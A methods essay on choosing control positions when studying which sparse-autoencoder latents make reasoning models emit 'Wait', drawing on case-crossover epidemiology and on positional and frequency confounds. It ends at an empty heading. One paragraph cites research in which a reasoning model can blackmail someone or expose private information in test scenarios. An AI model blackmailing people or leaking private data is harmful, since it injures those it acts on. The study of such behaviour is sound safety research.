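Epidemiologists call this a case-crossover study. Maclure proposed the design in 1991 for sudden events with brief triggers. It compares a person's exposure just before the event with the same person's exposure at other times. Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2022), in *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design*, illustrate it with a simplified version of a well-known study of exercise and heart attacks. Each patient reports whether they exercised in the hour before the heart attack and whether they exercised in the same hour a day earlier. Patients who gave the same answer for both times drop out of the calculation. The estimate is

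R = (number who exercised only before the heart attack) / (number who exercised only the day before).

The original study arrived at 5.9. Age, sex and genes can't explain that figure, because they were the same on both days.

In a text, the emission position corresponds to the hour before the heart attack. Suppose a researcher pairs each of 1,000 emission positions of "Wait" with a control position in the same text. If the latent is active only at the emission position in 300 pairs and only at the control position in 100, R is 300/100, or 3. To compare how strongly the latent fires, the researcher can use the average difference within pairs instead of R.

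Shahn and colleagues formally set out the conditions this design requires. The exposure's effect must be brief and the same for everyone, exposure must have no trend over time, and nothing that changes over time may cause both the exposure and the event. Their example of a violation is coffee, which might prompt someone to exercise and raise the risk of a heart attack in the same hour. For "Wait", the full stop is the shared cause. If the controls were random positions, the full-stop latent in the earlier constructed example would show the same 35-point gap within a single text. Because some of these conditions rarely hold exactly, Shahn and colleagues trust the design more for testing whether an exposure has any effect than for estimating its size.

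Studies of weather and health deal with a similar problem by matching controls on the day of the week. In *Ambient temperature extremes and neonatal mortality*, the controls for a death on a Wednesday in March 2018 are the other Wednesdays of that month. For "Wait", the equivalent controls are other sentence ends from the same stretch of text.

### Earlier only, both sides or fixed blocks

The original case-crossover design took its reference times only from before the event. Braeye and Hens (2020), in *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings*, explain why studies of exposures such as weather moved away from this. If exposure rises steadily, earlier times always have less of it, so the exposure looks harmful even when it has no effect. Taking reference times from both sides of the event cancels a steady rise, but events near the start or end of the study have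 a reference time on only one side, so their bias remains. To try to remove this bias, researchers using fixed strata divide the calendar into blocks in advance and use every other eligible day in the event's block as a control.

In a constructed example, a latent has no connection with "Wait", but its activity rises by 0.01 per token, from 0 at the start of the text to 4.00 at token 400, where the model emits "Wait".

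| Control positions | Average activity at the controls | False difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token 350 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Tokens 350 and 450 | 4.00 | 0 |
| The rest of a fixed block, 301 to 400 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

Fixed blocks do badly here because "Wait" happens to be at the end of its block. A "Wait" at token 301 would give the opposite error, −0.50, so the errors cancel over many texts if "Wait" is equally likely everywhere in a block. If its likelihood is proportional to its distance from the start of the block, a false difference of 0.17 remains. Braeye and Hens found this kind of bias in simulations based on Belgian cases of Legionnaires' disease. When the simulated cases followed a seasonal pattern and a long-term trend, fixed strata gave more bias than controls 14 days before and after each case. Adding the season or the year to the model removed the bias but reduced statistical power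 somewhat.

Averaging a control from each side of a position removes drift only if the drift is linear. If the latent stopped rising at token 400, the two controls would average 3.75 and leave a false difference of 0.25. Positions near the ends of a text also lack a control on one side. With controls 50 tokens away, this affects a third of the positions in a 300-token answer and 1% of those in a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

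Using more controls reduces noise. If the noise at each position is independent, going from one control to four cuts the variance of the difference by 37.5%. But *Core Concepts*, an overview of designs in which people serve as their own controls, warns that extra reference windows can worsen bias from things that change over time. They also bias the estimate when exposure follows a regular pattern. In *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency*, Kubota, Kelly and colleagues (2021) describe a drug that patients take in two of every three periods. With three control periods and a true odds ratio of 4, the standard regression for matched data gives 3.2.

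Counting pairs avoids the error. Of every nine cases, eight were taking the drug at the time of the event and have one drug-free control period each, while one was not taking it and has two control periods on the drug. The ratio of the two kinds of pair is 8 / 2 = 4. A latent that fires in runs of several tokens could bias the regression in the same way, so pair counts are a useful check.

### What the emitted token does to later positions

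Reference times after the event work for the weather because people falling ill doesn't change it. *Comparison of different methods in analyzing short-term air pollution effects* states that later times are allowed on the condition that the exposure doesn't change with case status. Text generation doesn't meet this condition. Once a language model has emitted "Wait", the token joins the context, and attention can carry information from it to every later position. The text that follows also usually differs from what the model would have written otherwise.

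A change in the latent's activity at one control position can hide a real difference or create a false one. Suppose the latent is 1 unit above its trend before "Wait", so its activity at token 400 is 5.00. It also fires while the model checks its work, which adds 2 units at token 450 and brings it to 6.50. The controls at 350 and 450 then average 5.00, which hides the real difference. Now suppose there is no real difference, but the checking passage lowers the latent by 2 units at token 450. The controls then average 3.00, compared with 4.00 at the emission position, which creates a false difference of 1.00.

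The emitted token can't influence earlier positions, because nothing in the model runs backwards along the text. Kubota and colleagues count the same property as an advantage of the original design, since the event can't influence exposures that came before it. Earlier-only controls are still standard in drug-safety research, where *Core Concepts* defines the design that way, but a review cited in *Ambient ozone exposure and children's acute asthma in New York City* found them in just 7.7% of air pollution studies. They should be the default for an emitted token, though the trend then has to be corrected another way.

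One option is to extend the trend forward from two earlier controls. In the example, activity is 3.00 at token 300 and 3.50 at token 350, so a straight line predicts 4.00 at token 400 and the false difference vanishes. However, extrapolation amplifies noise. If the noise at each position has variance σ², the estimate has variance 6σ², compared with 1.5σ² for one control on each side. The researcher therefore needs four times as many texts for the same precision.

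Another option is to measure the trend in texts where the event didn't happen. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes this as the case-time-control design. For "Wait", the researcher would measure the latent's rise between tokens 350 and 400 in texts without "Wait", then subtract it. In one simulated scenario in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, with a trend in exposure and a true rate ratio of 4, the correction removed about 98% of the bias. But texts without any "Wait" may come from easier problems, where the latent's trend could differ. A variant of the design uses future cases as the comparison group, which here would be texts whose first "Wait" comes well after token 400.

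Earlier positions can still be poor controls. Positions after a previous "Wait" are contaminated too, so the cleanest analysis uses only the first "Wait" in each text. Researchers should also leave out the opening tokens, where activations are often abnormal.

The distance between the control and the emission position also matters. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that makes an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model backtrack (abandon or recheck its current line of reasoning). The best direction came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. If a signal for "Wait" is already present there, a control 10 tokens back will contain it and hide the effect. Braeye and Hens advise against reference periods right next to the event for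 a similar reason. Plotting the latent's activity over the 100 or so tokens before "Wait" would show where the signal begins, so controls can come from before that point.

### Resampled continuations

If later positions are a problem because their context contains "Wait", the researcher can generate a version of the text without it. To do this, the researcher returns to the emission position, resamples until the model emits a different token, and lets the model continue. Token 450 in the new text can then serve as a later control.

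Comparing the two versions can't provide a control for the emission position, because they are identical up to that point. The new continuation also isn't neutral, because "So" enters the context just as "Wait" did. Averaging over many continuations at least weights each alternative by the probability the model assigns it.

A handwritten alternative, such as "So", could produce a continuation that the model would rarely write. Macar and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested inserted sentences in scenarios where a reasoning model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They compared handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other texts, with sentences that the model itself produced at that point and that had the intended meaning. In the blackmail scenario, the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of text in 11% of cases, compared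 with 25% to 28% for the others. The model's own sentences also changed the final decision far more.

Another difficulty is that removed content tends to come back. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that a resampled sentence often resembles the original, because the context leaves little else to say. Macar and colleagues found that models also bring the removed idea back later in the text. When the researchers required only that the replacement differ from the original, six kinds of sentence in the blackmail scenario seemed about equally important. When they also required that the idea never return, sentences that form a plan seemed more important than the rest.

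However, discarding continuations in which "Wait" reappears creates a selection problem. If the model has a 30% chance of writing "Wait" at each of four sentence ends, only 24% of continuations will not contain it, and these are probably the ones in which the model's confidence was highest. Other tokens are also rarely sampled when "Wait" was nearly certain to begin with. If its probability was 0.95, getting a different token takes 20 draws on average.

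Resampling is better suited to finding out how "Wait" affects the rest of the text. Using earlier positions in the original text as controls takes less compute and requires fewer assumptions when the question is why the model emitted "Wait".

### Reading the token's own position

The most basic mistake is to read the activation at "Wait" itself, which is one position too late. Software usually stores activations by token number, so if "Wait" is token 401, a search for it returns 401, but the emission position is 400.

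Reading the latent at the emitted token instead of the emission position can produce a large, misleading difference. Suppose a latent responds to the word "Wait" in the input, so it is active at every "Wait" and at 2% of other positions. Reading it at token 401, the "Wait" itself, gives 100% against 2% for the controls, while reading it at the emission position gives 2% for both. Moving the controls along by one token as well doesn't help, because that compares "Wait" with words like "So" and "The".

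Lists of the texts that activate a latent most strongly can cause the same confusion. The latents that Troitskii and colleagues found to promote "wait" fire most strongly on the tokens "wait" and "But", so the lists mostly show what these latents do once such a word has appeared. The latents' ablation scores don't have this problem because they come from the token before "wait".

A simple test for the error is to cut the text off just before "Wait" and run the model again. The activation at the emission position should be the same as before, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the recorded activation came from a position that is missing from the shortened text, it came from the wrong position.

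### How studies found latents before "Wait"

Troitskii and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with a single set of latents. Here the two were a reasoning model and the base model it came from. Ablating all 32,768 latents one at a time would have taken 32,769 runs per text. They approximated the result for latent j with

score(j) = activity of j × (direction of j · gradient of P),

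where P is the summed probability of the spellings of "wait". The gradient shows how P responds to a small push in any direction, so a latent scores highly if it is strongly active and its direction raises P.

Next they amplified or reversed each of the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring latents at ten strengths, starting from the token before the first "wait" in one text about prime numbers. They compared the results with each other and with the original continuation. Amplifying the lowest-scoring latents delayed the next "wait", as expected. Amplifying the highest-scoring latents also delayed it slightly, although they expected it to come sooner. They attribute this to amplifying the latents too strongly.

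A further test amplified four latents, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. The typical answer became 21% to 45% longer, both for latents that promote "wait" and for latents that suppress it. Answer length therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and without a random latent amplified at the same strength for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the increase is specific to these latents.

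The missing comparison is with earlier sentence ends in the same texts, where the model wrote something other than "wait". The same formula works there if the logit difference replaces the probability. If the formula used the probability, a latent that had the same effect on the logit in both places would score about 21 times lower where "wait" had a probability of 0.01 than where it had a probability of 0.30.

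Ward and colleagues used control positions. They had a language model label the sentences in reasoning texts on 300 prompts, then subtracted the average activation over all sentences from the average before backtracking sentences. Fewer than 2% of sentences were backtracking, so including them in the overall average makes little difference. But the averages pool different texts, so the resulting direction may partly reflect differences between texts in which the reasoning model backtracks and other texts. Adding the direction made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but in ordinary reasoning the direction was present nearly everywhere and didn't cleanly track backtracking. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several triggers. Subtracting averages within each text would show whether pooling is part of the reason the direction doesn't track backtracking more closely.

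In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) translated the activation just before "Wait" into vocabulary at every layer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, words such as "but" and "so" became prominent around layer 18, and "Wait" entered the top twenty at layer 21. This is the right position to read, but their main description has no controls. All 535 positions were followed by "Wait", so the same sequence might occur before any new sentence. When they asked the model to be detailed or concise, or pushed its activations in earlier layers, the probability of "Wait" and similar words rose or fell. This is evidence that those layers influence "Wait", but it doesn't show that the progression through the layers is specific to "Wait".

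### "Wait" before and after the answer

*Oops, Wait* distinguishes two kinds of "wait": rethinking, which comes before the probability of the correct answer jumps, and recall, which comes after. These two kinds need different controls. To locate the jump, the researchers cut each reasoning text at many points, asked the model for its answer at each one, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They placed the jump where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

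A claim that a latent makes the model rethink needs controls from before the jump, at sentence ends where the model continued without writing "Wait". Controls from after the jump would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of having found the answer.

The jump is awkward to use for sorting positions because its location depends on what the model wrote after "Wait". If a "Wait" leads the model to the answer, that result determines which group the "Wait" falls into. Sorting positions by the probability of the correct answer at that moment would be safer, because that probability depends only on the text so far. The same concern applies to the finding that a rethinking "wait" was about four times as likely in one model as in another to be followed by a large rise in this probability within 384 tokens. These "wait"s come before the jump by definition, so a rise would follow some of them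 even if they had no effect. A fair comparison would count rises after other sentence ends before the jump. The researchers describe their analyses as correlational.

Much closer controls exist for a "Wait" that comes after the answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) located the sentences in which three 32-billion-parameter models propose an answer. The models typically propose an answer six to ten times per text, and in 84% to 89% of texts all the proposed answers are the same. A backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" follows 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals but only 1% to 2% of the final ones. A researcher can therefore compare two sentences that give the same answer in the same text, one followed by "Wait" and the other not.

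The final proposal is still a flawed control because it always comes last, when the model is about to stop reasoning. Cheng and colleagues computed the direction that separates final from earlier proposals. In one of the models, the token this direction promoted most was the start of the tag that closes the reasoning, so the comparison partly reflects that the model is about to stop. Earlier proposals that were not followed by a backtracking word, which made up 38% to 48% of earlier proposals, are better controls for a claim about why the model checks an answer. The model also kept reasoning after these, and those that come before the "Wait" under study are not affected by it.

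Cheng and colleagues checked how much position mattered for another direction, which separates proposals the model rated with high confidence from those it rated with low confidence. High-confidence proposals tended to come later. To reduce this difference, they drew equal numbers of both kinds from each of four positions (the first proposal, the early half, the late half and the final proposal), which cut the gap in average position by 83%. The direction computed from this sample kept 89% of the original's effect on the probability of backtracking, so position accounts for little of that effect. The same correction is impossible for the direction that separates final from earlier proposals, because no earlier proposal can come last.

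## Confounding by position in the sequence

Even within one text, a control position always comes earlier or later than the emission position. That alone can change the activations, so a latent may activate differently at the two positions for reasons unrelated to "Wait".

### The first token

The difference is most extreme at the start of a text, where many models put a BOS token to mark the beginning of the sequence. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the activation at position 0 depends only on the token there, in every layer. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, gave two models eight different prompts that all began with BOS. The activation at position 0 was exactly the same for every prompt in every layer they measured. Its length peaked at about 14 times that of a typical activation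 vector further along the text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains where this size comes from. The first token can attend only to itself, so it goes through the same transformation in every text, which turns its activation towards one direction. One or two early layers greatly amplify activations in that direction, and the extreme values persist until layers near the end cancel them. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced extreme values at position 0, but the same tokens rarely did so at other positions.

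The first token is usually also an attention sink: it receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. Before each attention layer, the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length. If a few values are extremely large, rescaling shrinks the rest to almost zero, so later layers receive nearly the same vector from the first token in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that sinks appear in layers after those where the extreme values first appear.

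The effects of position depend on the model. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model, a strong attention sink appeared there. In a Qwen model, which doesn't add a BOS token, the sink formed at whatever token came first. Sun and colleagues found that training models with other kinds of normalisation removed most of the extreme activation values but left the sinks. The length of the activation vector is therefore worth plotting by position in the model under study before choosing controls.

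Full stops and newlines can also produce extreme values, because some early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves. "Wait" often follows a full stop, so researchers who use mid-sentence positions for comparison could mistake this effect of punctuation for a signal about self-correction.

### More context and different position encodings

Later tokens also have more text to draw on. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) explains that if the statistics of a text stay the same throughout, the average uncertainty about the next token can't rise as the context grows. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of the extra context as the drop in average loss (minus the log-probability of the actual next token) from positions 40–60 to positions 490–510. The drop was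 larger in models that duplicate or reuse layers than in an ordinary model trained on the same data.

Such a drop reflects the use of context only if later tokens aren't easier to predict for some other reason. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) shifts each text by a random amount so that every position is equally hard to predict on average. If the loss is still lower at token 100 than at token 90, the ten extra tokens of context must have helped. In a study of "Wait", uncertainty changes along the text, which is another reason to use the logit difference instead of the probability.

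Context can also determine whether a latent activates. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut the texts that activate each latent down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They excluded latents that activated too rarely, or that failed to activate on more than a tenth of their shortened texts. In Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma models, these exclusions removed 51% to 79% of latents, depending on the size of the autoencoder. Shortening a text also moves the token close to the start, so a latent that stops activating may depend on the lost context, the token's position, or both.

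Models also differ in how they represent position. Older ones such as GPT-2 use absolute encoding, which adds a position vector to each token's input vector. Most newer ones use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that each score depends on the distance between two tokens, not their absolute positions. *Give it Space!* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could read absolute position from the activations of encoder models, which attend in both directions. Depending on the layer, the classifier explained up to 99% of the variance in position with absolute encoding and 6% to 32% with rotary encoding.

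In chatbots, however, each token divides its attention among only itself and the tokens before it, so absolute position still affects attention. If every score is equal, the token at position 4 gives each of five tokens 20% of its attention, while the token at position 400 gives each of 401 tokens about 0.25%. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position adds to a prediction of attention once the distance between tokens is known. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, absolute position explained a further 30% of the variance for the first five positions, 3% for positions 12 to 24, and less than 2% after that. This kind of confounding should therefore be small for a "Wait" hundreds of tokens into a text, though the study measured attention rather than latents.

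Models use absolute position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studied a model that receives position vectors in its input and found attention heads that write the position into the activations a second time. Removing only this second signal raised the loss by 0.0117, which was 38 times the effect of control ablations.

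### Latents that respond to position

A latent can track position in the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined latents in Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Across 5,000 texts, they correlated the activation along each latent's direction with the distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They found latents that tracked each of these distances. A latent that tracks the distance from the last full stop could be mistaken for a "Wait" latent when compared with random controls, like the full-stop latent in the earlier example.

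Short test sentences make this kind of mistake more likely. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that mark nouns, verbs, pronouns and other parts of speech in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a large annotated corpus to select groups of latents, then checked them on simple sentences such as "I see the dog" and "There is a dog", where some latents that fired on "I" seemed to mark pronouns.

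To test whether latents that fired on "I" were responding to the word or to its position, Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of each sentence, as in "1. I saw the cute cat". The latents now fired on "1", so they had been responding to the first token. The researchers show one example and report that every case they tested behaved the same way, but they tested only one model and one autoencoder.

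No statistical adjustment could have revealed the error in the original sentences, because every one began with a pronoun, counting "There". Being first and being a pronoun always coincided in the data, so only new sentences could separate them. A study of "yes" has the same problem if "yes" is always the first token of the answer and all the control tokens come from later in the text.

### The token where a latent fires hardest

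Position also matters far from the start of a text, because the measured effect of a latent depends heavily on the token at which the researcher measures it. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent fires most strongly. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the dictionary, the set of latents that a particular autoencoder has learned. Two dictionaries can contain nearly the same latent but give it different activity levels, so its maximum falls on different tokens. A researcher who compares the latent's effect in the two dictionaries is then also comparing two tokens.

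In the constructed example below, the effects of latents X and Y vary between tokens but don't depend on the dictionary at all:

| Where the researcher measures | Effect of latent X | Effect of latent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary 1, at its own strongest tokens | 8 (token 50) | 3 (token 20) |
| Dictionary 2, at its own strongest tokens | 2 (token 90) | 5 (token 60) |
| Either dictionary, at tokens 50 and 20 | 8 | 3 |

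Under the usual method, the dictionaries appear to disagree about which latent matters more. Measuring both at the same tokens removes the disagreement.

To find out how often this happens, Noël trained six dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and six on the smaller Gemma-3-1B. Separately trained dictionaries normally can't be compared latent by latent, because latent 500 in one has no relation to latent 500 in another. Noël therefore gave each set of six the same random starting values. One dictionary was trained the standard way, and each of the others differed from it in one training choice. Two kept their directions close to the starting values, and the other three used a lower learning rate, fewer active latents or a different order of training text.

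For Gemma-2-2B, any two of the six dictionaries gave the same strongest token for a latent 13.9% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the tokens where each dictionary's latent was active would have produced a match 3.5% of the time. The match rate was therefore about four times chance, but two dictionaries still usually gave different tokens. For Gemma-3-1B, the match rate was 11.3%.

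More data makes the problem worse. As Noël increased the Gemma-2-2B test set from 96 to 384 and then to 1,536 sequences of 512 tokens, agreement fell from 18.1% to 13.9% and then to 10.0%. A larger test set contains more tokens on which a latent can reach its maximum.

### Splitting the variance

For each latent and dictionary, Noël removed the latent at up to six tokens and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The differences among all these measurements can then be split into parts:

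effect = overall average + latent + dictionary + (latent × dictionary) + position.

The latent term captures that some latents have larger effects than others in every dictionary, and the dictionary term captures that some dictionaries give larger effects for every latent. The product term, or interaction, captures differences between dictionaries that are specific to particular latents, like the reversal of X and Y above. The position term captures the remaining variation between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary.

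In an early run on Gemma-2-2B, with each dictionary measured at its own strongest tokens, position accounted for 67.4% of the variance, latents for 16.9%, dictionaries for 3.2% and the interaction for 12.5%. The choice of token therefore mattered more than the choice of latent. Because each dictionary had its own tokens, position could also have caused some of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries.

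Noël tested this by measuring all six dictionaries at the same tokens. For each latent, Noël used only tokens that activated it in every dictionary, and preferred those where the lowest of the six activity levels was high. The table gives the share of variance due to the interaction, using the same latents in both columns.

| Model | Latents | At each dictionary's own tokens | At shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
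| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from differences between tokens. The 0.0% means an amount too small to detect rather than exactly zero, because the method can produce negative estimates, which Noël reports as zero.

Noël also reports a reliability coefficient, which estimates how well a ranking of latents would hold up with another set of dictionaries:

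reliability = L / (L + I + P/n),

where L, I and P are the variances due to latents, the interaction and position, and n is 6 in this design. With shared tokens it rose from 0.738 to 0.869 on the larger model and from 0.634 to 0.767 on the smaller one. This isn't separate evidence, as Noël notes, because a smaller I raises the coefficient automatically. In the early run, for example, L = 16.9, I = 12.5 and P = 67.4 give 0.42, and setting I to zero would give 0.60.

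### How far the result goes

The rule for choosing shared tokens could exaggerate the improvement, since it favours tokens on which the dictionaries already agree. Noël therefore tried a second rule, which starts from every dictionary's strongest tokens and keeps those where all six dictionaries activate the latent. The interaction was still 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B. About half of the improvement on the smaller model may therefore come from how the first rule selects tokens. With only 36 latents left under the second rule, the gain in reliability on that model was no longer distinguishable from zero.

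Both rules also exclude latents that don't fire at a common token in all six dictionaries. The first rule kept 55% of the latents on the larger model and 35% on the smaller one. The exclusions can't explain the drop in the table, because both columns use the same latents. But the results describe only the latents whose positions were most consistent, and the problem is probably worse for the rest. Before the exclusions, the interaction was 18.4% and 24.8%.

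The dictionaries in this experiment were trained on only 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, so Noël checked whether released dictionaries also disagree. Gemma Scope dictionaries have no common numbering, so Noël paired latents whose directions were most similar. Across 15 pairs of dictionaries, paired latents had the same strongest token 30% to 48% of the time. Even among paired latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the figure was 52% to 60% in the two pairs of dictionaries that Noël examined more closely.

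This confirms that well-trained dictionaries disagree about the strongest token. It doesn't show that sharing tokens would remove as much of the variance. Testing that requires dictionaries with the same starting values, and no released set has them. All the results come from ablation on Gemma models, so they may not carry over to patching.

A claim about one emitted "Wait" avoids part of the problem, because the emission position is fixed and doesn't depend on the dictionary. The problem returns if the researcher picks or names the latent based on its effects at the tokens where it activates most strongly. A latent could have a large effect on some other word at those tokens and almost none just before "Wait". Researchers rarely report enough detail to check this. Noël reviewed five papers that remove single latents. One described its choice of position, which was a single hand-picked token,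 and the relevant sections of the other four didn't mention the choice.

### Averages that include position 0

Noël also found that a single abnormal position can ruin an average. Explained variance is a common measure of how well an autoencoder reproduces a model's activations:

explained variance = 1 − (squared error / total variance).

For one Gemma Scope dictionary, the fraction of variance explained was 0.863 without position 0 and −3.5 with it. A value of −3.5 means that the squared error was 4.5 times the total variance, so predicting the average activation would have done much better. The dictionary reproduced the activation at position 0 poorly, and that activation was so large that its error made up most of the total.

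Suppose the first of 512 activation vectors has length 14 and the others have length 1. The first vector's squared length is 196, so it contributes 28% of the total squared length. The first position can also have a large influence on the reference average in a mean ablation, or on a direction computed by subtracting one average from another. If the controls include position 0 and the cases don't, the direction will partly point away from the first token.

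### Effect per unit of perturbation

Ablating a latent subtracts its activity times its direction, so the change is larger for latents that fire more strongly. In Noël's data, the median size of this change ranged from 3.60 for the 10% of latents that fired least often to 14.76 for the 10% that fired most often.

Accounting for the size of a change can reverse a conclusion about its effect. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with latents of similar frequency in an untrained one. By raw KL divergence, the trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones (95% interval 0.46 to 0.96). Dividing the same measurements by the size of the change raised the ratio to 1.69 (1.17 to 2.50).

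The raw effect and the effect per unit of activity measure different things. Suppose latent A has an activity of 10 and removing it lowers the lead of "Wait" over "So" by 1.0 logit, while latent B has an activity of 2 and removing it lowers the lead by 0.4. A contributed more to this "Wait", but B has twice the effect per unit. The raw effect is the right measure for explaining why "Wait" was likely at this position. The effect per unit is better for comparing two latents' directions, or a latent with a control intervention of another size.

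Dividing by the size of the change also works better for some scores than others. For small changes, the logit difference grows roughly in proportion to the change, so dividing removes most of the influence of size. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples the divergence and still doubles the divergence per unit. Noël's reversal shows that size matters, but KL per unit only partly corrects for it. Using interventions of the same size is safer where possible.

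The length of the original activation vector also matters, because later layers rescale it. A change of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 100 turns it by about 6 degrees, but the same change turns a vector of length 1,400 by only 0.4 degrees. Ablating a latent at a full stop with extreme activation values could therefore appear to do very little, even if the latent would matter at an ordinary token. Reporting the size of the change as a fraction of the vector's length would reveal this.

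### Excluding, matching or adjusting

Analyses should nearly always exclude position 0. This removes only one token per text, and "Wait" is almost never the second token. If the model doesn't use BOS, they should exclude the first real token instead. Dropping the first 25 tokens or so would also remove most of the absolute-position effect that Ruscio and colleagues measured. Excluding every position with an unusually long activation vector is riskier, because it could remove the full stops that "Wait" follows.

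For full stops, it is better to use other full stops as controls, because they share whatever extreme values punctuation produces. As with patching, positions in different texts should be matched by role rather than by token number. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) do this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by dividing each text into labelled spans. In sentences about how long events lasted, "war" in one and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, even though one may have more tokens.

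They also show that adding up effects over all positions can be misleading. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they ranked the connections between components by importance in two ways, once letting positive and negative effects at different positions cancel and once adding up their absolute sizes. The two rankings disagreed on 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with about 4% for rankings made with the same method on different parts of the data. A latent that promotes "Wait" at sentence ends and suppresses it elsewhere could appear to have no effect if the two effects cancel.

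Matching requires cases and controls that overlap in position. If they don't, the researcher can move the text, as Bondielli and colleagues did with "1.". Adding 50 or 200 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt shifts every later token without changing the words immediately around it. If the latent's activity just before "Wait" changes a lot, it depends on position or on the added text. Trying several different added texts helps to separate the two.

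Matching too closely on position can also hide a real mechanism. Suppose a latent tracks how long the model has been reasoning without a check, and makes "Wait" more likely after 300 tokens. Controls at the same distance from the last check would have the same latent activity, so the latent would seem irrelevant even though position is part of the explanation. Ablating the latent at the position where the model emits "Wait" would still show its effect.

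Adjustment keeps all the positions and uses a regression to subtract the estimated influence of position. The regression has to match how that influence changes across the sequence. A straight line through 400 tokens will miss an effect concentrated in the first five, so separate categories for the opening tokens are better than a single slope.

The bigger difficulty is knowing what to adjust for. Noël tried to predict the variation between a latent's positions from three properties: how far along the text the token was, how active the latent was, and how the token ranked among that latent's strongest. Together they explained 0.5% of it. Position accounted for 67.4% of the total variance in the early run, so adjusting for all three would remove only about 0.3 percentage points. Other properties, such as the identity of the token or how certain the model's next-token prediction already was,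 might explain more, but the regression didn't include them.

A researcher comparing two latents or two dictionaries can measure both at the same token, which holds all the token's properties fixed without the researcher needing to know which ones matter. An emission position and a control position are different tokens by definition, so they can't be compared this way. Unexplained variation between them only adds noise if it is unrelated to whether "Wait" follows, and averaging over many pairs will reduce that noise. If the variation is related, it causes a bias that will remain however many pairs the researcher collects.

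## Matching control tokens on frequency and other properties

Cases and controls at the same position still differ in the next token. "Wait" is fairly rare in most text, while random control positions are mostly followed by common tokens such as "the" and "of". A latent that separates the two groups may respond to doubt, or only to how common the next word is likely to be.

### How frequency affects logits and activations

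Language models learn how common each token is before they learn much else. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, describe the usual order: models first predict from the frequencies of single tokens, then roughly from those of pairs, and only later from richer context. A model that knew only the frequencies would give token v the logit

ℓ(v) = log f(v) + constant,

where f(v) is the token's share of the training text. A word 100 times as common as another would lead it by log 100, or 4.6, in every context.

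Context moves the logits far from these starting values, but a latent can still push them back. Suppose a latent adds 0.3 × ln f(v) to the logit of every token v, where f(v) is the token's frequency. Ablating the latent lowers a word's logit by 1.4 relative to that of an alternative token 100 times rarer, which could be mistaken for an effect specific to that word. Comparing the word with an equally frequent alternative would cancel the effect. If there isn't one, the researcher can use two alternatives, one more common than the emitted token and one rarer. A latent that only tracks frequency would favour the emitted token over the rarer alternative but not over the more common one, so frequency alone can't explain an effect in the same direction against both.

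Training also treats rare and common tokens differently. The model's final matrix, the unembedding, has one row for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row and the activation vector. As He and colleagues explain, each prediction in training pulls the actual next token's row towards the activation vector and pushes every other row away. Rare tokens get very few pulls, and the rows of many tokens drift together along shared directions.

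Rare words also seem to have noisier representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words. The models agreed more about the more frequent words, and the pattern suggests that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency. If that is right, a word 100 times as common has a tenth of the noise, and a direction computed from common words will look cleaner than one computed from rare words even when the mechanism is the same.

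Frequency also correlates with other token properties. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which counted tokens in the Pythia models' public training data, notes that rare tokens tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, partly because many are names. Only 97 of the more than 900 whole words in its rarest main frequency band were in lower case. Spacing matters too, because "Wait" with a leading space and "Wait" without one are separate tokens, each with its own frequency.

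### Exact matching, bins and calipers

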